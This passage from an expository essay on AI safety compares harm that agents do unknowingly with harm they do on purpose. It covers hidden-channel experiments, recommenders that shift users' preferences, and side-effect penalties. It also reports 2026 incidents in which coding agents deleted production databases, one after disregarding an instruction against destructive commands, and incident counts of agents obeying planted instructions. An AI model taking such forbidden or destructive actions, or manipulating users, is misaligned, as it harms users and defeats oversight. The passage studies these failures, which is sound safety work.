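In every round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner on current reward alone, so the intended behaviour was to defect. The learner's policy is one number, which sets how often it defects. It can't observe its previous move or model how this round's move affects the next round's reward.

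With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It also makes small random changes to settings such as how fast each learner adjusts. The researchers scored each learner only on the last round of each interval and didn't change the reward.

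Many learners now failed, predicting more than 0.5 in the first test and cooperating in the second. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the second test and found that larger populations and shorter intervals led to more failures. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates, and shorter intervals give the method more chances to copy it.

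Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation explains why scoring a single round could favour cooperation, even though cooperating costs half a point in that round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it usually scores 0, while a settled defector scores −½. A cooperator that suddenly defects gets ½, but only once. They also tested a second explanation, that the added layer looks further ahead, by replacing population-based training with a procedure that adjusted learners to raise their total reward over an interval. Learners cooperated under this procedure only if the interval was longer than one round.

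Correlation can have this effect without a population. In another experiment, a single learner kept an average of the rewards that had followed each move and usually chose the move with the higher average. It gave no weight to future rewards, yet it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues started it with a cooperative previous move and an invented memory of defecting and getting a bad result. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

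Krueger and colleagues largely prevented these failures by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, a method called "context swapping". When a learner cooperates and then moves on, the learner that replaces it gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's score relative to the others. Learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time with a population of 10 and an interval of one round. Context swapping did not help in a simulated news recommender.

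These tests show that adding selection can make a learner exploit a channel it would otherwise ignore, with no change in the reward. They give little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because Krueger and colleagues built the channel in and made it easy to use. Evan Hubinger later wrote code to repeat parts of the prisoner's dilemma test, and Farquhar and colleagues reused the simulated recommender in their own experiment.

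### Why wide competence requires a model

The circuits and the learners did well in the conditions that selected them, but an agent that does well in many conditions needs something more. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision while someone else changes the world around it, for example by fixing one factor at a particular value, either with certainty or with some probability. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is the best expected score it could have achieved minus the expected score of its actual choice.

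Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is low after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model specifies which factors influence which others, and how strongly. If the regret is zero, the reconstruction is exact in almost all cases, and for small regrets its error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

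Their proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a forecaster earns one point for correctly predicting whether a field will be wet tomorrow, and rain wets it on 20 per cent of days. The owner announces that he will turn on the sprinklers with probability *q*. The chance of a wet field is then *q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*), which passes one half when *q* is 0.375. A perfect forecaster switches from "dry" to "wet" there, so anyone who sees where she switches can work out that the chance of rain is 20 per cent. If she may lose up to 0.1 points per prediction on average, she could switch anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.44, and an observer could only place the chance of rain between about 11 and 27 per cent.

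The 2024 theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every factor in its environment, which few real agents could do. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its score by changing the environment. This holds for the forecaster, whose prediction doesn't make the field wet, but not for a farmer whose pumping lowers the water table. The theorem therefore leaves out the kind of effect that an unaware agent fails to model. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption served mainly to simplify the proofs. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in MultiAgent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) calls it a strong assumption, since many real tasks don't satisfy it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) then proved the result for agents whose actions affect their surroundings, such as a robot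 that moves and transforms products in a factory.

Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without changing the environment, in a theorem on agents that can pursue many goals. Their proof uses either-or goals that require the agent to bet on whether a transition will happen at most *k* times in a series of attempts, or more often. The value of *k* at which the agent switches its bet reveals the probability of the transition. Their error bound also applies to unreliable agents if the chains of sub-goals are long enough. If an agent handles chains of 501 sub-goals but may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, its behaviour still reveals the probability of an even-odds transition to within 0.1.

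Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The model they recovered from its behaviour still had a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

Three papers in 2026 changed the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. If an agent handles chains of 101 sub-goals and always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best success rate, its behaviour reveals the probability of a 50/50 transition to within about 0.12. An agent that randomises must therefore still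 learn how its environment works.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average across a set of test goals. Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Different hidden mechanisms can also produce the same observations, so competence may show that an agent can predict what it will observe without showing that it knows the mechanism behind those observations.

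Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the 2025 theorem requires too much of an agent. They prove that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and current situation will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. For instance, an agent that is 99 per cent as good as the best possible agent at each sub-goal is less than half as good over a chain of 69 sub-goals. They conclude that real agents know only parts of the world, and that an agent can often succeed even if its model of matters irrelevant to its task is completely wrong.

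They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. If the agent does well on those goals, the error for that transition is at most

[ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) ] / (1 − 2δ)

For *n* = 50, δ = 0.1 and a transition probability of 0.5, the bound is about 0.04, compared with about 0.11 for the 2025 bound. However, their test compares the agent's behaviour with the true probability, so an auditor can use it only for a transition whose probability is already known. It would not help a designer find a channel that the designer has also overlooked.

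What an agent must know to be competent therefore depends on what it is competent at. A farmer could prosper through every change in weather and crop prices without knowing about her neighbour's well, if the well never affects her income. But if she profits from buying her neighbour's land, and keeps making good choices whatever happens to the water table and the land market, then she must have some model of how they are connected. A widely competent agent has to model the channels that serve its goal, but it may never model a channel that harms only other people.

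### Telling selected exploitation from planned exploitation

Suppose the government bans the sale of farmland between neighbours, so that pumping at the boundary earns only 8 again. A farmer who dried up her neighbour's well on purpose hears about the ban, compares 10, 11 and 8, and pumps heavily next season. The farmers who inherited the practice from their parents also hear about it but see no connection with their pumps, so they keep pumping at the boundary. The practice declines only as their farms fail.

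Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. This suggests a test in which the experimenter changes what the channel does, tells the agent, and records its first choice before it receives any new reward. Psychologists use much the same method when they teach a rat to avoid sugar by making it ill after it eats some, then watch whether it still presses the lever that delivered sugar.

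| Announced change | Farmer who planned the exploitation | Farmer who inherited the practice |
|---|---|---|
| The government bans land sales | Stops pumping at the boundary | Continues |
| The neighbour's well moves to the other side of the farm | Moves her pump to that side | Keeps pumping in the old place |

The agent's first choice after the announcement matters most because a fast learner could adapt within a few rounds by trial and error. The experimenter should also announce a change in something the agent certainly models, such as the price of wheat. If the agent ignores this news too, it may not have understood or believed the announcements, and its failure to react to the land ban is then little evidence that it doesn't model the channel. Krueger and colleagues' learners couldn't be tested this way, because a policy made of one number cannot receive news. With a language model,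 the announcement should state only the changed fact, because a fuller explanation might teach the model about the channel.

An agent could also pass the test because selection covered many announced changes of this kind. Such an agent might never plan in the ordinary sense, but if it kept its regret low across a wide enough range of changes, the theorems imply that its policy would contain an approximate causal model. It could then adapt its exploitation to new conditions much as a planner does. Training an agent in more varied conditions, usually to make it more reliable, therefore also makes it less likely to stay ignorant of consequences it could exploit.

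Fragile exploitation can also persist. The evolved circuits couldn't recover when their surroundings changed because the algorithm had stopped adjusting them. A system that keeps learning while people use it can lose one unmodelled source of reward and come to depend on another through the same trial and error.

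## How much harm unintended effects do compared with intended ones

Keeping an agent ignorant is a good bargain if the harm it does by accident is much smaller than the harm it might do on purpose. On the two farms, the farmer's pumping costs her neighbour $50,000 if she knows about the shared water and is selfish, $20,000 if she doesn't know, and nothing if she knows and is considerate. Suppose a water engineer is deciding whether to tell her, and believes that she is considerate with probability *p*. In thousands of dollars, the neighbour's expected loss is (1 − *p*) × 50 if the engineer tells her and 20 if he doesn't, so telling her is better when *p* is more than 0.6. In general, informing an agent reduces the expected harm when

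*p* > 1 − (unintended harm / intended harm)

As the two harms converge, the engineer needs less and less confidence in the farmer's character.

| Unintended harm | Intended harm | *p* must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

If the accidental harm is larger, the engineer should inform her regardless of his opinion of her. But if an agent could do 5,000 units of harm on purpose and only 20 by accident, *p* would have to be above 0.996 to justify telling the agent. Kumar and Garrabrant have such cases in mind when they say that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people.

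The threshold falls to about 0.55 if the engineer also counts the farmer's income, because the two farms together then make 10 if the farmer is considerate, −9 if she is unaware and −32 if she is selfish. It rises instead to 0.67 if even a considerate farmer does 5 of harm, perhaps because she misjudges the water table. If the farmer is indifferent, she pumps heavily whether she knows or not, so telling her makes no difference. The engineer can therefore ignore that possibility and tell her if she is more than one and a half times as likely to be considerate as selfish.

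The amount of harm also depends on how long it continues. The unaware farmer sees no damage on her own land, so she pumps heavily every season. Suppose this costs her neighbour 20 each season, while a selfish farmer would cost him 50 once, after which he would sell up and leave. By the third season the unaware farmer has cost him 60, more than the selfish one would have. The engineer should have told her about the damage at the start.

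### Recommenders that change their users

Designers rarely know in advance how much harm either kind of effect will do, but simulations give some idea of how they compare. Farquhar and colleagues tried their path-specific method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. The method relies on whatever it is meant to protect being hard to harm by accident, but in this simulation accidental harm is easy to cause.

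The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a neural network sees a sample of users, chooses an article type for each and earns a point for every click. Users who click become more likely to come back, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever type of article they see. Every 10 steps, population-based training replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. This favors networks whose users have developed predictable tastes, which creates an incentive to change users' tastes.

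Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that determines which networks get copied. The new score was an estimate of how many clicks a network would have earned if it had not influenced its users' tastes. They tried three assumptions about how tastes would develop without that influence: they would stay as they were at the start, they would change as they would under random recommendations, or each user's preference for their favourite topic would slowly grow stronger. They did not protect users' loyalty to the site from influence, since they thought it fair to win loyalty with good service.

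They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds. All three versions slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation version slightly ahead. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The method did what it was designed to do, but tastes still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations.

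Accurate recommendations caused more drift because they kept favouring the same topic. Suppose each article adds 0.003 to a user's interest in its topic. After 100 random recommendations, each of the 10 topics has gained about 0.03, so their order has barely changed. After 100 recommendations of the user's favourite, that topic alone has gained 0.3. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, which moves learners between groups of users, reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. But it eventually made the networks more accurate, which increased the drift.

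Farquhar and colleagues assumed in their simulation that people come to like what they see. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing an incentive doesn't protect something unstable, but it is no evidence that real tastes are unstable. It also can't show how large the harm is, because they did not claim to know which tastes users ought to have.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest a way to measure how far a recommender has shifted its users' preferences. They use the term "natural shift" for how a user's preferences would have developed without the recommender, and approximate it with a recommender that chooses at random. They then score the items a user picks by the preferences the user has at the time, the preferences the user started with, and the preferences the user would have had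 after a natural shift. A system that has moved its users' preferences far from what they would have been does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. All the users start near 130 degrees. Their choices are more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a system can earn more engagement by moving them there. Some systems optimised only for the user's next choice, while others optimised for long-run engagement. Each kind had two versions, one trained on the first score alone and one on the sum of all three, which penalises unnatural shifts.

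| System | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted system without a penalty got the most engagement and shifted its users the most. The short-sighted system had no incentive to plan such a shift, but it still pushed users in the same direction, less strongly.

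These totals fit the break-even rule. The short-sighted system without a penalty can stand for the unaware agent, and the two far-sighted systems for informed agents with bad and good goals. The informed agent then has the higher expected total when

16.05*p* + 6.33(1 − *p*) > 9.69

which holds when *p* is above about 0.35. Using only the starting and natural scores, the threshold is about 0.43. Both are lower than the farm's 0.6 because the accidental shift is a larger share of the deliberate one. The figures are only illustrative, though. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would manipulate people, and they trained the penalised systems on the same total that judges them.

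The penalty worked better for the system that could plan, so foresight made deliberate avoidance more effective, just as it had done for manipulation. The short-sighted system with a penalty reached 12.90, well short of 16.05, because it considered the penalty only one step at a time. The far-sighted system's restraint reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent.

All of this requires a model of how people change. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, each a series of 10 choices, to predict a user's next choice. They had to assume a rule that connects preferences to choices, but the network learned how preferences develop. They could then use it to simulate users' reactions to a system before its release. A far-sighted system with a penalty, trained only on the network's simulated users, scored 15.52 when tested on the "real" simulated users, compared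 with 3.36 for a far-sighted system without the penalty. The network overestimated the score of the system without the penalty, at 7.17, but still ranked the two correctly.

The same network would help anybody who wanted to manipulate users, and this danger leads Kumar and Garrabrant to prefer systems that don't model people. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), takes the opposite view. According to its abstract, short-sighted systems also cause unwanted shifts, and capable systems that avoid them are preferable to "artificially stifling the capabilities of the system".

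It is much less certain how often real recommenders shift people's preferences. *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* uses automated accounts to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from users' own preferences. When a heavy viewer of partisan videos switches to moderate ones, the sidebar stops reflecting the old habit within roughly 30 videos, and the home page adjusts more gradually. The study concludes that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence. If so, accidental harm of this kind is small on YouTube and the threshold for *p* is high. But the study measures which videos an account watches, and a person's beliefs could change even if their viewing doesn't.

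### When the harm comes with the goal

If the actions that serve an agent's goal also tend to be harmful, the agent will regularly do harm without intending it.

Suppose a news site has 10 posts to choose from for each user, and one of them would radicalise that user. An agent that wants to radicalise people always shows that post, while one that knows nothing about radicalisation shows whichever post is most interesting. If interest is unrelated to radicalisation, the unaware agent picks the dangerous post one time in ten, and an informed agent is the better choice only if *p*, the chance that its goals are good, is above 0.9. If the dangerous post is also the most interesting one half the time, the threshold falls to 0.5. If it is always the most interesting, the unaware agent shows it every time, as the malicious one does, and any chance of good goals makes the informed agent better.

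The mobile game in Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, where the AI goes on choosing opponents with the flashy weapon after its designers have removed the incentive, depends on such a correlation. The AI has to learn what drives sales from cases like these:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's opinion | Player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain weapon | Both equally good | Plain weapon |
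| Flashy | Flashy weapon | Flashy is better | Flashy weapon |
| Flashy | Flashy weapon | Both equally good | Never observed |

The designers score the AI on the last row, in which the player has learned to use the flashy weapon but hasn't changed opinion. This never happens, so the AI has to guess. The other two rows fit equally well with the theory that opinions drive purchases and the theory that skills do. If the AI adopts the second theory, replacing the player's new opinion with the old one doesn't change its predictions, so the AI behaves as though the designers had done nothing.

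More data may help, but Armstrong and Gorman argue that the few players who learn the flashy weapon without changing their opinion will be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores how well weapons work and buys the prettiest. The AI would then use evidence from that artist to plan for every player.

Holtman comments on the post that a recommender can only choose from what it has, so if every available item changes people's opinions, it will change opinions however its designers score it. Holtman adds that designers can protect more variables, such as the player's skill as well as the player's opinion, but each one they protect makes the AI less able to sell anything. If they protect enough variables, Holtman says, it would be simpler to choose opponents with a random number generator.

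### When the harm pays for the goal

Another reason unintended harm can be systematic is that the things people value compete for limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, where increasing any of them uses up some of a limited supply of resources. An agent pursues an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and people would always prefer more of the ones it omits.

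Their first theorem states that if the agent's improvements settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and the site starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus quality, which are easier to measure.

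| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system improves the site, because revenue and quality were scarce. It then continues past the best point and leaves the site worse than it was at the start. An agent trying to minimize diversity and well-being could not have pushed them any lower, so for those two attributes the accidental harm equals the deliberate harm and the break-even probability falls to zero.

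In that example the damage stops at zero. The paper's second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the loss to be arbitrarily large, in the sense that for any incomplete objective, any attribute it omits and any chosen level of value, a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that optimisation ends below that level. The condition is that, for every level of value, the set of achievable states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition if each attribute adds separately to value and to resource use, every extra unit uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resource never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows.

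The theorem also requires that nobody changes the objective and that the agent eventually gets as close as possible to the best score. An ignorant agent may not meet the second requirement. A planner that doesn't know that cutting diversity would free up room for advertisements may never find the best score, and its ignorance then limits the harm. A system that learns by trial and error can find the improvement without understanding it. The unaware farmer is between these two cases. She doesn't know that she and her neighbour share the same water, but she knows that more water means a bigger harvest, so every improvement in her pumps brings his well closer to running dry. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among papers on limiting an agent's optimising power, and in the example a weaker system that stopped partway would have done good.

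Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine an agent that must keep the omitted attributes at their starting values. Any gain in its score is then a real gain. But in the example the site has no spare resources, so the agent can do nothing useful and the value stays at 16. The agent would also need to know which attributes to leave alone, and the researchers expect that list to be long and partly unknown.

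Designers can do better by revising the objective as they go, provided the agent doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest course is to switch it off immediately. If it doesn't, the designers should ask it to improve whatever currently gives the most value per unit of resource. At the start of the example, an extra unit of resource brings seven times as much value through revenue or quality as through diversity or well-being. The designers therefore ask for revenue and quality, watch the other two fall, and stop the agent when all four reach 5, where value is at its maximum of 20. The agent doesn't need to know about diversity or well-being, but the designers must be able to measure both and act before the agent goes too far.

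### Software agents that misjudged their reach

Accidental harm is common in deployed systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks and counted changes that the user had not authorised. They occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved what the user wanted. They were most common when requests were ambiguous, but the rate was 8.4 per cent in tasks where the request was clear and the hazard came from how the files and tools were connected.

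*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents, collected from public bug reports. The most consequential failures happened during ordinary work with no attacker involved, partly because the agents did not understand their environment well. Bug reports probably undercount attacks, though, since attackers have no reason to file them.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) is broader, covering 199 incidents that include attacks. In 82 of them the main cause was that the agent obeyed instructions from an untrusted source, often ones an attacker had planted. In another 25 it acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient. In 27 it went beyond its task, and in 27 more it took a drastic step that would normally need someone's approval. The last three groups add up to 79, nearly as many as the first. Of the 72 incidents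 that happened in real use, 32 involved data loss, the most common harm. These figures only count incidents, and the break-even rule also depends on how much harm each incident did.

Three incidents from 2026 give some idea of how much harm unintended effects can do. In each, there is evidence that the agent misjudged how far its action would reach.

The best documented case happened in February to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform and wrote about it under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases according to a "state file" listing everything it manages. The file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of what already existed. Grigorev stopped it, asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates,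 and then copied the old file across. Claude Code unpacked the file, which replaced the current list with one that included the live platform, and ran Terraform's destroy command. That deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups. Amazon found a surviving copy and restored the data 24 hours later.

The agent almost certainly misjudged what the command would delete. Before running it, the agent explained that Terraform should remove the resources because Terraform had created them. But Terraform also managed the live platform, which was on the list the agent had just unpacked. Grigorev let the command run because he too believed that it would delete only the duplicates. Fortune (2026) also attributes the loss to a setup mistake that led the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev accepts the blame, and adds that he rejected the agent's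 advice to keep the two projects separate because he wanted to save a few dollars a month.

In July, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, says the agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command empties a scratch database before using it, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. All 22 tables were lost or reset, including those holding the site's users and reviews. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it was to blame. Backups and other sources supplied most of the missing data.

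A mistake is by far the most likely explanation, since a comparison doesn't require erasing the thing compared. It is less clear whether the agent didn't know that the command empties the scratch database or didn't realise which database it had named. The whole account depends on the developer's Reddit post, and the AI Incident Database also presents it as the developer's report.

The third case is the least certain. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access key on the user's machine that worked for the entire account, and used it to delete a storage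 volume as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Abdelwahab says agents often have no model, or a wrong one, of the difference between a live system and a test copy. The hosting company later recovered the data.

The founder's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, quotes the agent as saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. But the agent wrote this afterwards, when the founder asked for an explanation, and a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did. Knowing more about the volume might have stopped the agent, but it had already disregarded an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked.

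An intruder who only wanted to delete these databases could hardly have done more damage to them. When a single command can destroy something, accidental harm is nearly as great as deliberate harm, and the break-even probability is near zero. The two harms are not quite equal, because an intruder could also have stolen the data or searched for the remaining backups. Still, an agent with this much access is safer if it knows which database is live, unless the agent is very likely to want to destroy that database.

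## Whether an agent can avoid harm it cannot predict

An agent that doesn't know which database is live cannot deliberately protect the live one. It might still leave that database alone for other reasons. Users may have complained about an earlier deletion, or the agent's objective may penalise changes that are hard to undo. The agent may also follow the practices of a careful engineer, or assume the worst about any command it has never run. Any of these can prevent the harm, but none is deliberate avoidance, because the agent never predicts the harm.

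### Learning from complaints

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its side effects. The agent works out how well it could do at its task, and people tell it which of its actions have effects they dislike. It turns their reports into penalties and then chooses

the policy with the lowest expected penalty, among all policies with expected task reward ≥ best possible reward − slack

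The slack is how much task performance the designers are willing to give up. Suppose the farmer's neighbour complains, and she learns penalties of 0 for moderate pumping, 20 for heavy pumping and 50 for pumping at the boundary. With a slack of 1, she can accept 10 instead of 11, so she pumps moderately. With a slack of 0.5, only heavy pumping earns enough, so she continues with it however much her neighbour loses. Because the task always takes priority, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

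The farmer can learn to pump moderately without knowing about underground water. Trial and error can teach an agent to avoid a channel it doesn't model, as well as to exploit one. Avoidance learned this way is equally fragile. If the neighbour digs a new well elsewhere, the farmer's penalties are still based on the old one.

The agent needs to observe the conditions that lead to the harm, though not the harm itself. If a car's sensors don't register puddles, the car can only connect a pedestrian's complaint with a road or a speed. It will then either drive slowly on that road even in dry weather or keep splashing people when it rains. Complaints also come after the harm, and only from people who can trace it to its source. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, note that feedback is often expensive. *Adaptive Querying for Reward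 Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that an agent learned efficiently from both explicit and implicit feedback in four simulated domains.

### Penalising large changes

An impact measure doesn't wait for complaints. It penalises the agent for changing the world, whether or not anybody has said that the change matters. Relative reachability, a measure due to Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, compares the agent's situation with a baseline, such as the situation if it had done nothing:

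penalty = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(actual, *s*))

*R* measures how easily the agent can reach state *s*. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. Suppose a robot could arrange a room in ten ways. Its quickest route pushes a box into a corner, where the robot can't get it out, and this puts six of the ten arrangements out of reach, so the penalty is 0.6. If the quick route earns 10 and a longer one earns 8, the robot takes the longer one once the designers multiply the penalty by more than about 3.3, without anyone having to tell it that the box is important.

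Attainable utility preservation, due to Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise it by

penalty for action *a* = average over the auxiliary goals of | *Q*(*a*) − *Q*(do nothing) |

Here *Q* is how well the agent could achieve an auxiliary goal after the action. The formula counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from gathering power it doesn't need. Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a set of game levels in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules and a careless agent easily destroys the patterns. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects and still complete its task, with a modest loss in performance.

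*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) offers an explanation of why preserving an agent's ability to achieve a random goal could protect things people care about. It uses a game in which the agent learns its true objective only after a delay. Until then, the agent should remain able to achieve a wide range of objectives that might turn out to be the true one. Similarly, a builder who has to clear a site before seeing the plans would be wise to leave the old trees standing, because the plans might include them and they would be hard to replace.

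Both penalties depend on what the agent can represent. Suppose the farmer's states describe her pumps, her crops and her bank balance. However she pumps this season, she can reach the same states next season, so every penalty is zero and she pumps heavily. If her states included the water level in the neighbour's well, heavy pumping would incur a penalty, but then she would no longer be unaware. Saisubramanian and colleagues accordingly list relative reachability as a method for side effects that the agent can observe. Impact measures are useful for an agent like the tenant who knows that the neighbour hears the piano but not that the neighbour minds, but not for one like the tenant who has never thought about sound.

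### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a design that limits harm the agent doesn't represent at all. It starts with a baseline that gives each action a probability, based for instance on how likely a careful person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the baseline. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the design as a compromise between a person and a utility maximiser.

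A quantilizer throws away the lower-ranked part of the baseline and scales up the rest. It therefore never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the baseline does. If *c*(*a*) is the harm done by action *a*, and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the baseline

If the careful person would cause a disaster one time in a thousand and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in a hundred. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is or whether the agent knows about it.

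Suppose careful farmers in the district pump moderately in 970 seasons out of 1,000, heavily in 28 and at the boundary in 2. The harm to their neighbours averages 0.66 a season, so the harm from a farmer who quantilizes with *q* = 0.1 averages at most 6.6 a season.

| Farmer | Neighbour's loss if she maximises | Her choices if she quantilizes (moderate / heavy / boundary) | Neighbour's expected loss if she quantilizes |
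|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 20 | 72% / 28% / 0% | 5.6 |
| Informed and selfish | 50 | 70% / 28% / 2% | 6.6 |
| Informed and considerate | 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0 |

The limit restrains both ignorant and malicious agents. It also lowers how sure the water engineer must be that the farmer is considerate before he tells her about the shared water, from more than 60 per cent if she maximises to about 15 per cent (1 − 5.6/6.6) if she quantilizes.

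The unaware farmer gives up some income for this protection, averaging 10.28 instead of 11. If she sets *q* to 0.01 to earn more, the top hundredth of the baseline consists entirely of heavy pumping, and she behaves exactly like a maximiser. According to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the neighbour's well fails only after three heavy seasons in a row. Careful farmers, choosing independently each season, would pump heavily in all three about once in 46,000 tries, but the unaware quantilizer would do so about once in 46. Her risk is a thousand times higher because the limit of 1/*q* applies separately to each season. She could avoid this by quantilizing over whole three-season plans, but that is harder because she would need a baseline for plans.

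The method also assumes that the agent sees whatever the careful person sees. Suppose careful farmers pump heavily only in wet years, when it does no harm. Their expected harm is then zero, and so is the limit. But a farmer who can't tell wet years from dry ones and has learned only how often careful farmers pump heavily will sometimes do so in a drought.

Real systems usually have to learn the baseline from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a related method, which penalises an agent for departing from a model of a trusted person. The model is uncertain about what the person would never do, so it gives small probabilities to strange actions, which an agent that optimises hard can exploit. If the person would never take an action but the model gives it a probability of 0.001, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could take it one time in ten. The paper proposes using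 a pessimistic model that rules out any action the person might never take. In extreme cases it rules out every action, leaving the agent with no acceptable option.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the reward only partly matched what the designer wanted. In one, a pinball game, an agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, agents that maximised the reward got high scores in ways the designer didn't want, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's own measure. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation of the human players in two environments, but in the third, a hopping robot simulation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better.

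Carey also proves that the guarantee requires a limit on how much good the things left out of the reward can do, but not on how much harm they can do. If careful people do a great deal of good that the reward leaves out, a quantilizer may drop the actions that do it, and imitation then has the better guarantee.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

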